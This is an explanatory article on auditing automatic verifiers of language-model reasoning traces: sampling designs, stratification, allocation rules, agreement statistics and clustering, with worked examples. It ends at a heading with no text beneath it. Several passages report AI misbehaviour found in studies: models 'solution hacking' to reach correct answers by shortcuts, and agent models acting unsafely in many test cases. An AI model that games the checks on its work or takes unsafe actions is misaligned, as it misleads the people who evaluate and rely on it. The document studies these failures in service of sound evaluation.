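# Human Audits of Model-Generated Reasoning: Sampling, Known-Answer Checks and Annotator Accuracy Thresholds

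## What a human audit of model reasoning does, with one audit in outline

A human audit of model reasoning checks the accuracy of an automatic verifier. A large language model usually writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and researchers call this written reasoning a trace. People can't read thousands of traces, so researchers use a verifier, either a rule-based program or another language model, to mark each trace as flawed or sound and often to name the kind of flaw. This mark is the predicted label, a prediction of what a careful human reader would decide. In an audit, people read and label a few hundred of the same traces, preferably without seeing the predicted labels. Researchers then compare the two sets of labels to learn how far they can trust the verifier on the traces nobody read.

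Much of the arithmetic comes from medical screening, where everyone gets a cheap, fallible test and doctors need to know how likely a positive result is to be correct.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

Most reasoning benchmarks count how often a model's final answer matches a reference answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a correct answer as necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution, since a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

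How often that happens depends heavily on the problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", where a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut that skips the reasoning the problem's author wanted to test. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct were hacks of some kind. On easy textbook problems, the overall rate was only 2.2%.

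The primes case also shows how much an audit's findings depend on the definition of a flaw. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching run is certainly correct, and a reader could fairly accept the search as a solution. Ren and colleagues count it as a hack because it replaces the number theory they think the problem is about.

Other traces contain plainer errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in the reasoning of models working on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models of the R1 family gave the correct final answer with the mistake still in the trace in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to count defects in the traces of one model, nemotron-3-super, on a competition mathematics exam. Traces with right answers averaged 0.99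 defects, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, compared with 4.86 and 2.31 for traces with wrong answers.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models mostly do not use their erroneous steps as premises for the final answer, often because they backtrack and abandon the path. A trace may therefore contain a flawed step that the answer does not depend on. Even a trace without errors may not show how the model got its answer, since *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that a written rationale can leave out the factors that drove the result. Readers of traces judge the text the model wrote, which is useful when people or other programs will rely on that text.

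### Why verifiers label the traces and people check the verifiers

Grading model reasoning by hand is slow. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours to grade 200 solutions step by step, about two and a half hours for each. In *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four undergraduates graded 864 olympiad-level proofs in about 90 hours, giving only one verdict per proof. Even assuming a faster pace, the paper estimates that labelling its full training set of some 20,000 proofs by hand would take at least 1,200 hours. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific research, where models can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them and other models' judgments cannot reliably establish that a result is valid.

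Different kinds of verifiers make different mistakes. Rule-based ones can reject an answer that is equivalent to the reference but written differently, and superficial cues can sway model judges, as the *Primer* points out. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37.3 on theirs.

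A rule can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values, and used a detector to record whether each model verified its results. The detector counted any repeated calculator call as a check, so it recorded verification even when a model was stuck in a loop. This explains 12 of the 14 cases where a human reviewer disagreed with the detector.

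Adding more machine judges helps, up to a point. Yang and colleagues used three models as judges, collected five judgments on each proof, and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. Human reviewers then checked samples from 30 batches, each containing the proofs from one combination of problem source, prompting method and generating model. In the 18 batches that passed, the reviewers agreed with 94.3% of the machine labels on average. In the worst rejected batch, they agreed with half, even though the machine judgments had been unanimous. The human checking took under 100 hours.

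*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies that used model judges on medical material. The median number of human evaluators was two, and 13 studies involved no human experts.

### The basic measures

Ren and colleagues audited their own verifier, a panel of language models that votes on whether a solution is a hack. Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions without seeing any verdicts. These are the counts for 293 of them, with "flawed" standing for hacked:

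| | Experts: flawed | Experts: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier: flagged | 63 | 32 | 95 |
| Verifier: unflagged | 40 | 158 | 198 |
| Total | 103 | 190 | 293 |

Prevalence is the share of traces in a set that have the flaw according to the experts, whose labels are treated as correct. Here it is 103 of 293, or 35%.

Precision is the share of flagged traces that are truly flawed: 63 of 95, or 66%. Recall is the share of truly flawed traces that the verifier flagged: 63 of 103, or 61%. A verifier can buy recall with precision by flagging almost everything, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

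F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and the usual one when the labeller is a person or a medical test. Specificity is the chance that a labeller marks a sound trace as sound, here 158 of 190, or 83%. The miss rate among unflagged traces is the share of them that people find flawed, here 40 of 198, or 20%. This rate matters to anyone who plans to treat unflagged traces as safe.

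The experts and the panel gave the same label to 221 solutions, which is 75.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. If both had handed out labels at random, in the proportions shown by the totals, they would still have agreed on 55.2%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and rescales what is left:

kappa = (0.754 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, though the value also depends on how evenly the labels are spread across the categories.

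Papers differ on which class they call positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats correct responses as positive, so its "sensitivity" corresponds to specificity in the table.

### Four questions, four designs

People may read a few hundred traces to learn how good the verifier is, how common flaws are, which model is worse, or whether readers can apply the categories consistently. Each purpose needs its own way of choosing traces, and a sample chosen for one can give badly misleading results for another.

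An auditor measuring a verifier needs many flawed traces and many sound ones, in any convenient ratio. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), blinded readers judged 200 outputs from a larger machine audit and found 100 of them invalid. The verifier had rejected 98 of those 100, and its verdicts matched the readers' on 196 of the 200. An even split lets the auditor estimate both kinds of error equally well, but not how often invalid outputs occur in use.

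Precision in particular depends on how common flawed traces are, so a figure from such a sample does not apply where flaws are rarer. Suppose a verifier has the sensitivity and specificity from Ren's table and only one trace in twenty is flawed. Out of 1,000 traces, it would catch about 31 of the 50 flawed ones and wrongly flag about 160 of the 950 sound ones. Its precision would be 16%, compared with 66% in the audit.

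To estimate how common flaws are in a population (all the outputs the conclusions are to cover), an auditor needs a random sample in which every output's chance of selection is known. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) drew 400 pairs of test cases uniformly from 6,913, giving each pair a chance of about 5.8%, and three reviewers examined every sampled pair. The share of faulty pairs in the sample directly estimates the share among all 6,913. If only 1% of items are flawed, however, a sample of 400 will contain about four flawed items, far too few to measure how well a verifier finds them.

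It is tempting to skip the draw and report the share of traces that the verifier flagged. But on average that share depends on the verifier's errors as well as on the flaws:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher. A model that is right half the time would score 60% on average. The two kinds of error can also cancel. Ren's panel was wrong about 72 of the 293 audited solutions, yet it flagged 32.4% of them, close to the 35.2% that the experts found hacked.

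*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) states that researchers can correct for the verifier's known error rates only if those rates come from a sample drawn by the same probability design, because a conveniently chosen validation set may be easier or harder to label than the population. When researchers deliberately balance a sample, the raw rates describe only that sample, as *Wrong but Useful* (2026) warns of its own figures.

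Comparing models requires enough traces from each one and a verifier that errs about equally often on all of them. Of the 14 disagreements between Adeniji and colleagues' detector and their reviewer, ten came from nemotron-3-ultra, the model that looped most, while three other models had none. Ranking those models by the detector's verification rate would therefore have meant ranking them partly by how much they looped.

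Ren and colleagues faced a related difficulty, because some of the models they compared were also on their judging panel. They barred each model from judging its own solutions, accepting a drop in agreement with the experts from 77.7% to 75.4%. The rule also makes a panel member's solution harder to count as hacked, because both remaining judges must say so, while two votes out of three are enough for any other model's solution. When they compared successive versions within a model family, they switched to a single judge from outside that family.

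An auditor can learn whether people apply the categories consistently only by having at least two of them label the same traces independently. Adeniji and colleagues gave 40 randomly chosen traces to two annotators who saw no labels, and the annotators' kappa with each other on verification was 0.29. The detector's kappa against the earlier reviewer was also 0.29. If people agree no better than that, a low score for the detector may reflect a vague category as much as a bad rule. Ren's table doesn't show whether experts agree, because a single expert labelled each solution and then reviewed their own work. A second expert might well have passed the search for six primes.

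### One audit in outline: World Models in Words

*World Models in Words* (Bourigault, May 2026) is a framework for testing vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions about physical scenes. The model has to reply with a trace in four fixed parts: the initial state of the scene (objects, relations, forces and variables), the transition (which physical law applies and its effect), the resulting state, and the answer. Because the form is fixed, a program can check each part separately.

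The controlled scenes come from 17 families of introductory physics: inclined planes, projectiles, collisions, pulleys, springs, circuits, fluids, heat, free fall, friction, circular motion, waves, levers, buoyancy, optics, pendulums and electromagnetic induction. Bourigault tested seven models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, InternVL3-78B, and the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

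The verifier combines a set of rules with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Under the rules, for example, gravity must point downward, a mass cannot be negative, and the predicted change must have the same sign as the effect the trace describes. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the trace and returns its own verdict. The verifier flags the trace if either part finds an error. It sorts errors under nine labels: object, relation, force, state, transition, intervention, temporal, unit/scale and faithfulness. A temporal error confuses before and after, and a faithfulness error means that the answer does not fit the trace.

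For the human audit, Bourigault specified a sample of 400 traces, stratified (drawn separately from defined groups) by scenario family, model and predicted label. Scenario families appear in proportion to their share of the dataset, and the seven models have equal numbers of traces. Traces with rare predicted labels (temporal, intervention and unit/scale) make up a larger share of the sample than of the dataset, so that there are enough of them to measure.

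Fifty of the 400 traces are gold-check items, which have known correct labels and test the annotators' attention. All fifty are sound, so they can't show whether annotators miss flaws in unsound traces.

Two annotators who knew introductory physics read the traces. Neither was an author or had worked on the verifier. They saw the image, the question, the reference answer and the model's trace, but not the verifier's output. Working independently, they marked each component of the trace as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and chose from the nine failure labels for each incorrect one. They then discussed their disagreements. Cases they could not resolve were marked ambiguous and excluded from the main figures. Sessions lasted at most two hours to limit fatigue.

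The analysis included an annotator's labels only if the annotator answered at least 40 of the 50 gold-check items (80%) correctly.

The protocol also sets rules for how each failure label may be used. A label counts as primary quantitative evidence if the verifier's F1 against the annotators is at least 0.70 and the kappa is at least 0.65. If the F1 is between 0.50 and 0.70, the label is reported with a caveat. If the F1 is below 0.50, the label is used only for qualitative discussion, not for comparing models.

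Bourigault reports results for four labels and for all audited labels pooled. The last column gives the share of cases in which the verifier abstained:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 4.8% |
| Transition | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 6.5% |
| Faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 2.1% |
| Unit/scale | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 11.3% |
| All audited | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 7.2% |

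The two annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.72. State, transition and faithfulness therefore qualify as primary evidence, but unit/scale, at 0.68, falls just short and carries a caveat.

This audit supports the claim that between 18% and 42% of each model's correct answers rest on physically invalid traces. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, at 18%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 24%. Four models lay between 31% and 35%, and the small Qwen model had the highest rate, at 42%. The gap between the lowest and highest is much narrower as a share of all questions, because Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76% of them correctly and the small Qwen model answered 42%. Correct answers with invalid traces make up about 14% of all questions for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for the small Qwen model.

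Bourigault presents the traces as commitments that a user or another program might act on, not as a record of how the models computed their answers. The verifier produced the seven rates by processing 194 or 244 examples per model. The annotators' reading is the reason given for trusting the verifier's labels.

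## Deciding which outputs can be drawn: population and strata

Auditors draw conclusions about many outputs that nobody has read. They can justify those conclusions only if they choose which outputs to read at random and record how they did it. They define the population, list every output in it, choose the variables for grouping the outputs, draw at random within each group, and record each output's chance of selection.

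### From a population to a recorded draw

Defining the population means deciding which models, prompts and problems the conclusions will cover. Bourigault, for example, collected about 48,000 outputs under several kinds of prompt, using generated diagrams and problems from three existing benchmarks. For the four models available only through their developers' services, the verifier passed 36.3% of traces on the generated diagrams but 19.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images. An auditor who read traces from only one of these sources would learn little about the verifier's accuracy on the other.

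Bourigault's protocol leaves the population of the human audit unclear. It asks for equal numbers of traces from the seven models, so the population should be traces those models wrote. But the script that produces the sample file instead processes 200 reference traces known to be correct and 3,200 altered copies, each with one deliberate error. The plan to oversample temporal and intervention errors makes sense only for the models' own traces, because those errors are not rare in the altered copies, which contain 400 cases of each, compared with 232 force errors. If the annotators read altered copies, their labels would measure how well the verifier catches neat, single edits, and Bourigault warns that real model errors may be more diffuse.

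Once the population is clear, the auditor needs a list of every output in it. An output missing from the list cannot be selected, and missing outputs are often unusual. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models act safely as agents, with a panel of language models judging each action. One model, STAIR-Llama3-8B, produced no action in 112 of 1,249 cases, typically because it reasoned at length and then refused. Those cases never reached the judges. If they all counted as safe, the model's unsafe rate would fall from 40.3% to about 37%.

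A sampling list that is too broad mainly wastes annotators' time. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) used language models to decide which grants to US universities had research as their stated purpose. People then read 651 of the 121,070 distinct grant descriptions. The list included grants outside the total Koomullil wanted to estimate, and 39 of the 651 descriptions added no money to that total.

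The auditor then divides the list into strata. Each output must belong to exactly one stratum, and the auditor must know which one before anybody reads the output. Predicted error labels may not meet this requirement, because a verifier can give one trace several labels. Bourigault's verifier attached 813 error labels to 776 traces, even though it passed many of those traces as valid. Without a rule for such cases, a trace with two labels has two chances of being selected. The auditor can classify each trace by the first check it failed, as Bourigault does in a chart of error types.

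Within each stratum, the auditor draws at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the labels establish little without this step. Suppose annotators read 400 of 10,000 traces and find 100 flawed. The other 9,600 could all be sound or all be flawed, so the share of flawed traces could be anything from 1% to 97%. If the 400 were drawn at random, the extremes would be very unlikely, and the auditor could calculate how unlikely.

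Finally, the auditor records the inclusion probabilities. If the auditor takes 20 of the 500 traces in a stratum, each has a probability of 4%. The probabilities can differ widely, because the auditor can correct for them by weighting. Koomullil's ranged from 0.00016 to 1. But they are hard to reconstruct later, so it helps if software saves them automatically. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a library that returns them with the selected items when the probabilities are unequal. Bourigault publishes neither the inclusion probabilities nor the number of audited traces under each label, so readers cannot apply the correction.

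### What family, model and predicted label each contribute

Grouping traces by scenario family guarantees that every family is covered. In a simple random draw of 350 traces, a small family such as optics would get 17 or 18 on average but could get only ten by chance. Proportional quotas prevent this by giving 17 or 18 traces to the smallest families and about 24 to fluids, the largest. Coverage matters because some of the verifier's rules are specific to a family, so it could work well on most families and badly on one. For an inclined plane, for example, it checks the stated physical rule for words such as "incline" and "second law".

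Grouping outputs by model allows comparison, and drawing the same number from each model makes their results about equally precise. However, if the models have different numbers of outputs, this also makes the inclusion probabilities unequal, which is easy to overlook. Bourigault ran four models on 194 examples each and three on 244. If the population is one trace per model and example, drawing 50 traces from each model gives each trace a 26% chance of inclusion for the first four models and 20% for the other three.

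Grouping by predicted label ensures that the sample contains enough flawed traces to measure recall. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with a measured recall of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 0.91 if recall was measured on 300 positive cases, and from 0.72 to 0.96 if it was measured on 30.

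The predicted label is also the most useful variable for stratifying statistically. Stratifying reduces uncertainty to the extent that the strata differ in what the auditor wants to measure, and the predicted label is a direct guess at what annotators will decide. Koomullil's six strata reflected how three language models had voted on each description, from unanimous agreement that it named research to unanimous agreement that it did not. With a simple random sample, a statistical model that used all the machine labels would have cut the variance by a factor of seven. After this stratification, the same model narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%, because the strata had already captured most of the information in the labels.

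The estimate remains unbiased even if the verifier is inaccurate, as long as the auditor samples randomly within each stratum and uses the right weights. A poor verifier produces strata that differ less, so the auditor gains less precision.

The danger comes when the auditor forgets the strata during the analysis. Suppose a verifier has flagged 1,000 of 10,000 traces. As with the panel of Ren and colleagues in the previous section, 66% of the flagged traces and 20% of the unflagged ones are flawed. The auditor has people read 200 of each:

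| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in the population | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Flawed traces in the population | 660 | 1,800 | 2,460 |
| Traces read | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Flawed traces found | 132 | 40 | 172 |

An auditor who simply counts the sample will report that the verifier caught 132 of 172 flawed traces, a recall of 77%. In the population it caught 660 of 2,460, or 27%. The apparent prevalence of flawed traces is also too high, at 43% instead of 25%. Only precision is correct, at 66%, because it depends on flagged traces alone.

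Ignoring the other two variables would usually cause less error, because family quotas follow the population and equal numbers per model depart from it only slightly in Bourigault's case. But some labels were oversampled, so if Bourigault calculated the verifier's recall on unit/scale errors without weights, the true figure is probably lower than the published one.

### 1,190 cells for 350 traces

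The most obvious way to use three grouping variables is to cross them, so that each combination becomes its own stratum, or cell. The running example has 17 families, seven models and ten outcomes (nine error labels plus valid), which makes 17 × 7 × 10 = 1,190 cells. After setting aside the 50 gold-check items, the auditor has 350 traces to distribute, so at least 840 cells will have no traces sampled.

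Reading more traces would not solve the problem, because there are too few. An auditor needs at least two traces from a cell to see how much they vary, so the full grid would require at least 2,380. With a single kind of prompt, the seven models produced only 1,508 traces in total, an average of 1.3 per cell.

Crossing variables works when it produces few strata. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) crossed years with the subsets used for cross-validation to make 20 strata, and took at least two labels from each within budgets of 100 to 450. With around 1,190 cells, the auditor can control only the total number of traces for each family, each model and each label.

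Those totals are small. With 50 traces from a model and a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. With about 20 traces from a family, it is 22 points. The margin on a difference between two models is about 20 points, even before any allowance for weighting. The annotators' labels alone therefore could not separate Claude Opus 4.7 from GPT-5.5, whose published rates of invalid traces among correct answers differ by six points.

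Those published rates come from the verifier, so the comparison is fair only if the verifier errs about equally often on every model. Fifty traces per model allow only a rough check of this. If the verifier flagged half of a model's 50 traces, its precision on that model would be estimated from 25 traces, and an estimate of 84% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Meeting several quotas with known probabilities

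Controlled sampling chooses at random among selections that all meet the quotas. An auditor who instead went through the list, taking any trace that still fit the quotas, would give traces near the top a better chance of being drawn than those near the bottom, by an unknown amount.

Suppose an auditor wants ten traces from two models, A and B, and two families, pulleys and springs, with five from each model and five from each family. An even split would need 2.5 traces from each combination, which is impossible, so the auditor tosses a coin. On heads, the auditor draws three pulley traces and two spring traces from model A, and two pulley traces and three spring traces from model B. On tails, the auditor swaps these numbers between the models. Either way, the sample meets every quota exactly, and each combination contributes 2.5 traces on average. If a combination contains 25 traces and the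 auditor draws at random within it, each trace has an inclusion probability of 10%.

Balanced sampling extends the same idea to larger problems. The auditor first gives every trace a probability of selection, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 50 for each model and to the relevant quota for each family and label. An algorithm called the cube method then changes the probabilities in random steps that keep all the quota totals fixed and leave each trace's probability unchanged on average. A trace enters the sample when its probability reaches one and drops out when it reaches zero. With 17 families, seven models and ten outcomes, at most 32 traces remain undecided at the end. The auditor settles those with a final random draw, which may miss some quotas slightly.

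No sampling algorithm can draw more traces from a stratum than the stratum contains. If the verifier gave only 12 traces a temporal label, the auditor can take at most 12, even if the quota is 20.

Auditors who want a simpler design can stratify by model and predicted label alone and draw five traces from each of the 70 resulting cells. They sort each cell by family and take traces at equal intervals down the list from a random starting point. This spreads the sample across families, and each trace's inclusion probability is five divided by the size of its cell. If a cell has fewer than five traces, auditors take them all and draw the remainder from other cells.

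The auditor can also have a program shuffle the list and accept each trace that still fits the quotas. The inclusion probabilities have no simple formula, but the auditor can estimate them by running the program 100,000 times and counting how often each trace is selected. This works only if the program makes every choice. With any of these methods, the margins of error also depend on how often pairs of traces enter the sample together, so the usual formula is only an approximation.

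### Traces that come in clusters

The margins above also assume that each trace provides independent information, but traces on the same problem often don't. A confusing diagram can cause errors in several models' traces, and an unstated assumption about friction can make the verifier misjudge every trace about that scene. Bourigault's models were each run on at most 244 examples, so a sample of 350 traces probably contains many that share a problem.

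The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of traces per cluster, such as the traces on one problem, and ρ is the correlation within clusters. ρ is 0 if traces in the same cluster are no more alike than traces from different clusters, and 1 if all traces in a cluster get the same result. The effective sample size is the number of traces divided by the design effect.

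Suppose the 350 traces cover 100 problems, with 3.5 traces per problem, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.75, so the 350 traces give about as much precision as 200 independent ones. At a rate of 50%, the margin of error grows from 5.2 to 6.9 points. Larger clusters reduce precision much more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 responses per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. For recall, cluster size is the number of flawed traces per problem, because recall is measured only on flawed traces.

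Similar traces don't always need this correction, because clustering depends on how researchers drew the sample and not on correlation alone (*GYROval*, 2026). If an auditor draws individual traces at random from a complete list and makes claims only about that list, the usual margin of error is correct even if traces on the same problem are alike. The correction is needed if the auditor draws whole problems and reads several traces on each, or wants to generalise to problems not on the list.

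The same reasoning applies to models. Bourigault's seven models are strata if the conclusions concern only those seven, since all of them are in the sample. If the conclusions concern vision-language models in general, the models are clusters, and seven is very few. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard corrections. It reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

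Researchers can also estimate the effect of clustering directly from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a cluster as a single observation if its results are perfectly correlated and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. Anglin found in simulations that when there are few clusters, the margin of error needs a larger multiplier as well as a corrected sample size. With seven clusters, the usual rule raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.45. Shang and colleagues, whose 1,249 test cases derive from 152 original scenarios, repeatedly resampled whole scenarios with all their variants.

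The way clusters are defined can change a result considerably. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily misleading passages draw models away from answers they know. Models chose the planted wrong answer 46 percentage points more often after a false passage than after a true passage about the wrong date, place or entity. When the researchers grouped questions by their original source question or, for minimum-wage data, by US state, the interval around that difference was 42–50 points. When they also merged groups that shared documents or wrong answer options, the number of clusters fell from 489 to 132 and the interval widened to 30–57 points. The difference was still distinguishable from zero, but a smaller effect of the order in which models saw the true passages no longer was.

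Bourigault reports margins of error of at most 2.5 points for all the main results, which looks too narrow even without clustering. With 194 independent examples, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of six points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 1,100 examples.

### Two recent designs: AURA-Eval and MisleadQA

Shang and colleagues stratified their audit sample by the verifier's uncertainty. Five language models judged each output, and they sampled from cases where these judges were unanimous, had a majority or were tied. Three people then labelled each case independently. Of the 243 cases that remained after quality checks, 86 were unanimous, 140 had a majority and 17 were tied.

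This was an efficient way to find out where the judges fail. People agreed with the panel on whether an action was safe in 37 of 38 unanimous cases (97.4%) but in 29 of 46 majority cases (63.0%). A simple random sample might have contained few of the difficult cases and made the judges look uniformly good.

The overall agreement of 78.6% is much harder to interpret because it depends on the audit's mix of easy and hard cases. Shang and colleagues do not report how often the five judges would be unanimous across the whole benchmark. If they were unanimous on half the outputs and had a majority on the rest, overall agreement would be about 80%. If they were unanimous on nine in ten, it would be 94%.

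The audit of action safety also covered only four of the 20 models, all from the group the researchers class as frontier models, so outputs from the other 16 could not be selected. The benchmark's most striking results concern weaker models, which acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of cases where the request could not be fulfilled safely. The audit provides no direct evidence of how accurately the panel judged these weaker models.

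Wang and colleagues checked something different: whether their 959 questions and the accompanying passages were built correctly. They grouped the questions by source and by the kind of mismatch, and drew 150:

| Source and mismatch | Questions | Drawn | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-wage data, time | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Minimum-wage data, location | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
| SituatedQA, time | 183 | 35 | 19.1% |
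| SituatedQA, location | 184 | 35 | 19.0% |
| AmbigDocs, entity | 192 | 50 | 26.0% |

They fixed the sample before annotation began, using a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same text. Within each group they ranked the questions by hash value and took as many as they needed from the ranking. Anyone with the list and the seed, a number fed into the calculation, can reproduce the sample, so the researchers could not have replaced an awkward question or drawn again unnoticed after seeing the annotators' answers. They could have tried many seeds beforehand, but the one they used, 20261007, looks like a date, which suggests they had few to choose from.

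The selection also made no use of model responses or error labels, so it could not favour questions on which models had done well or badly. Two annotators reviewed each question, and both approved 149 of the 150. This supports the claim that faults are rare, but one faulty question shows little about what kinds of fault remain. Two language models had earlier flagged 266 of the 1,100 candidate questions, and a human reviewer had initially kept 155 of those. Drawing extra questions from that group would have been more informative, because it would have tested the reviewer's decisions where they were most likely to be wrong.

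An auditor can combine the strengths of both designs by defining strata from the verifier's labels, ranking traces within each stratum by hash, and publishing the seed and the stratum sizes before anyone reads the traces.

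## How many items each stratum gets, and why rare categories get extra

Once the strata are fixed, an auditor has to decide how many traces people will read from each one. Statisticians call this allocation. Three rules are common, and they can give very different margins of error for the same number of labels.

### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Suppose the audit can collect n labels from a population of N traces divided into H strata. Stratum h contains Nₕ traces, and the auditor draws nₕ of them.

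| Rule | Labels for stratum h | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | nₕ = n / H | Estimates of similar precision for every stratum |
| Proportional | nₕ = n × Nₕ / N | A sample that mirrors the population |
| Neyman | nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ(NₖSₖ) | The smallest error in one overall figure |

The sum in the last row runs over all the strata. Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum. For a yes-or-no label it depends only on pₕ, the share of traces in the stratum that are flawed:

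Sₕ = √(pₕ × (1 − pₕ))

The standard deviation of a stratum's sound-or-flawed labels is 0.5 when half the traces are flawed and zero when all are flawed or all are sound. Neyman allocation therefore gives more labels to strata that are large, mixed or both. In a stratum where nearly every trace is sound, the hundredth label adds little information beyond the first fifty.

*Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* notes that equal and proportional allocation don't start from a precision target. To apply them, an auditor needs to know only the number and sizes of the strata. Neyman allocation also requires each stratum's standard deviation, which nobody knows until people have read some traces.

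When strata differ in cost per unit, the number of units drawn from each should also vary in inverse proportion to the square root of that cost, according to *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistical office (GUS). If a flagged trace takes four times as long to read as an unflagged one, the auditor should halve the ratio of flagged to unflagged traces in the sample. Flagged traces may well take longer, since annotators often have to name the error as well as find it.

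### Four ways to spend 400 labels

An invented population shows how much the choice matters. A verifier has processed 10,000 traces and flagged 500 of them:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Truly flawed | 400 (80%) | 190 (2%) | 590 (5.9%) |

The standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40 among flagged traces and √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 among unflagged ones. Multiplied by the stratum sizes, these give 200 and 1,330, so Neyman allocation assigns the flagged traces 400 × 200 / 1,530, or about 52 labels. The standard error of the estimated prevalence is

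standard error = √( Σ (Nₕ/N)² × Sₕ² / nₕ )

Precision depends only on the flagged traces, so its standard error is 0.40 divided by the square root of the number of flagged traces read. Both standard errors are in percentage points:

| Design | Flagged read | Unflagged read | Error in prevalence | Error in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 380 | 1.18 | 8.9 |
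| Equal | 200 | 200 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Proportional | 20 | 380 | 0.82 | 8.9 |
| Neyman | 52 | 348 | 0.77 | 5.5 |

These figures omit the finite population correction, which multiplies a stratum's standard error by √(1 − nₕ/Nₕ) to account for reading a large part of it. The correction matters most when annotators read 200 of the 500 flagged traces, where it would lower the standard error of precision from 2.8 to 2.2 points.

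Neyman allocation is designed to give the most precise estimate of prevalence. Matching its precision would take about 455 labels with proportional allocation, about 620 with equal allocation, and about 950 with a simple random sample. The simple random sample does worse than the proportional one, even though both contain about 20 flagged traces, because that number varies by chance in the random sample. Most flagged traces are flawed, so the estimated prevalence varies with it.

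Equal allocation assigns too few labels to the unflagged traces. Each of the 200 that people read represents 47.5 in the population. The auditor expects to find four flawed traces among the 200, and finding a fifth would raise the estimated prevalence by almost half a percentage point.

Equal allocation moves from third place to first when the auditor is estimating precision. It would let the auditor report 80% precision with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. With proportional allocation the margin is about 17.5 points, too wide to tell a good verifier from a mediocre one. An auditor who cared only about precision should read only flagged traces, but equal allocation also measures the miss rate among unflagged traces, with a standard error of one point. The best allocation therefore depends on which figure the auditor wants to publish.

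Most auditors want more than one estimate, and a compromise loses less accuracy than the table suggests. In this population, an auditor can read anywhere from 20 flagged traces, the proportional share, to 120 and estimate prevalence at least as well as under proportional allocation. Reading 120 lowers the standard error of precision to 3.7 points. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article published by Statistics Canada, proves that the error changes little near the optimum when designers mix proportional and Neyman allocation. The usual mixture is half and half, which here means 36 flagged and 364 unflagged traces. Its error in prevalence is the same, to two decimals, as under Neyman allocation.

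### Guessing the variation before anyone has read the traces

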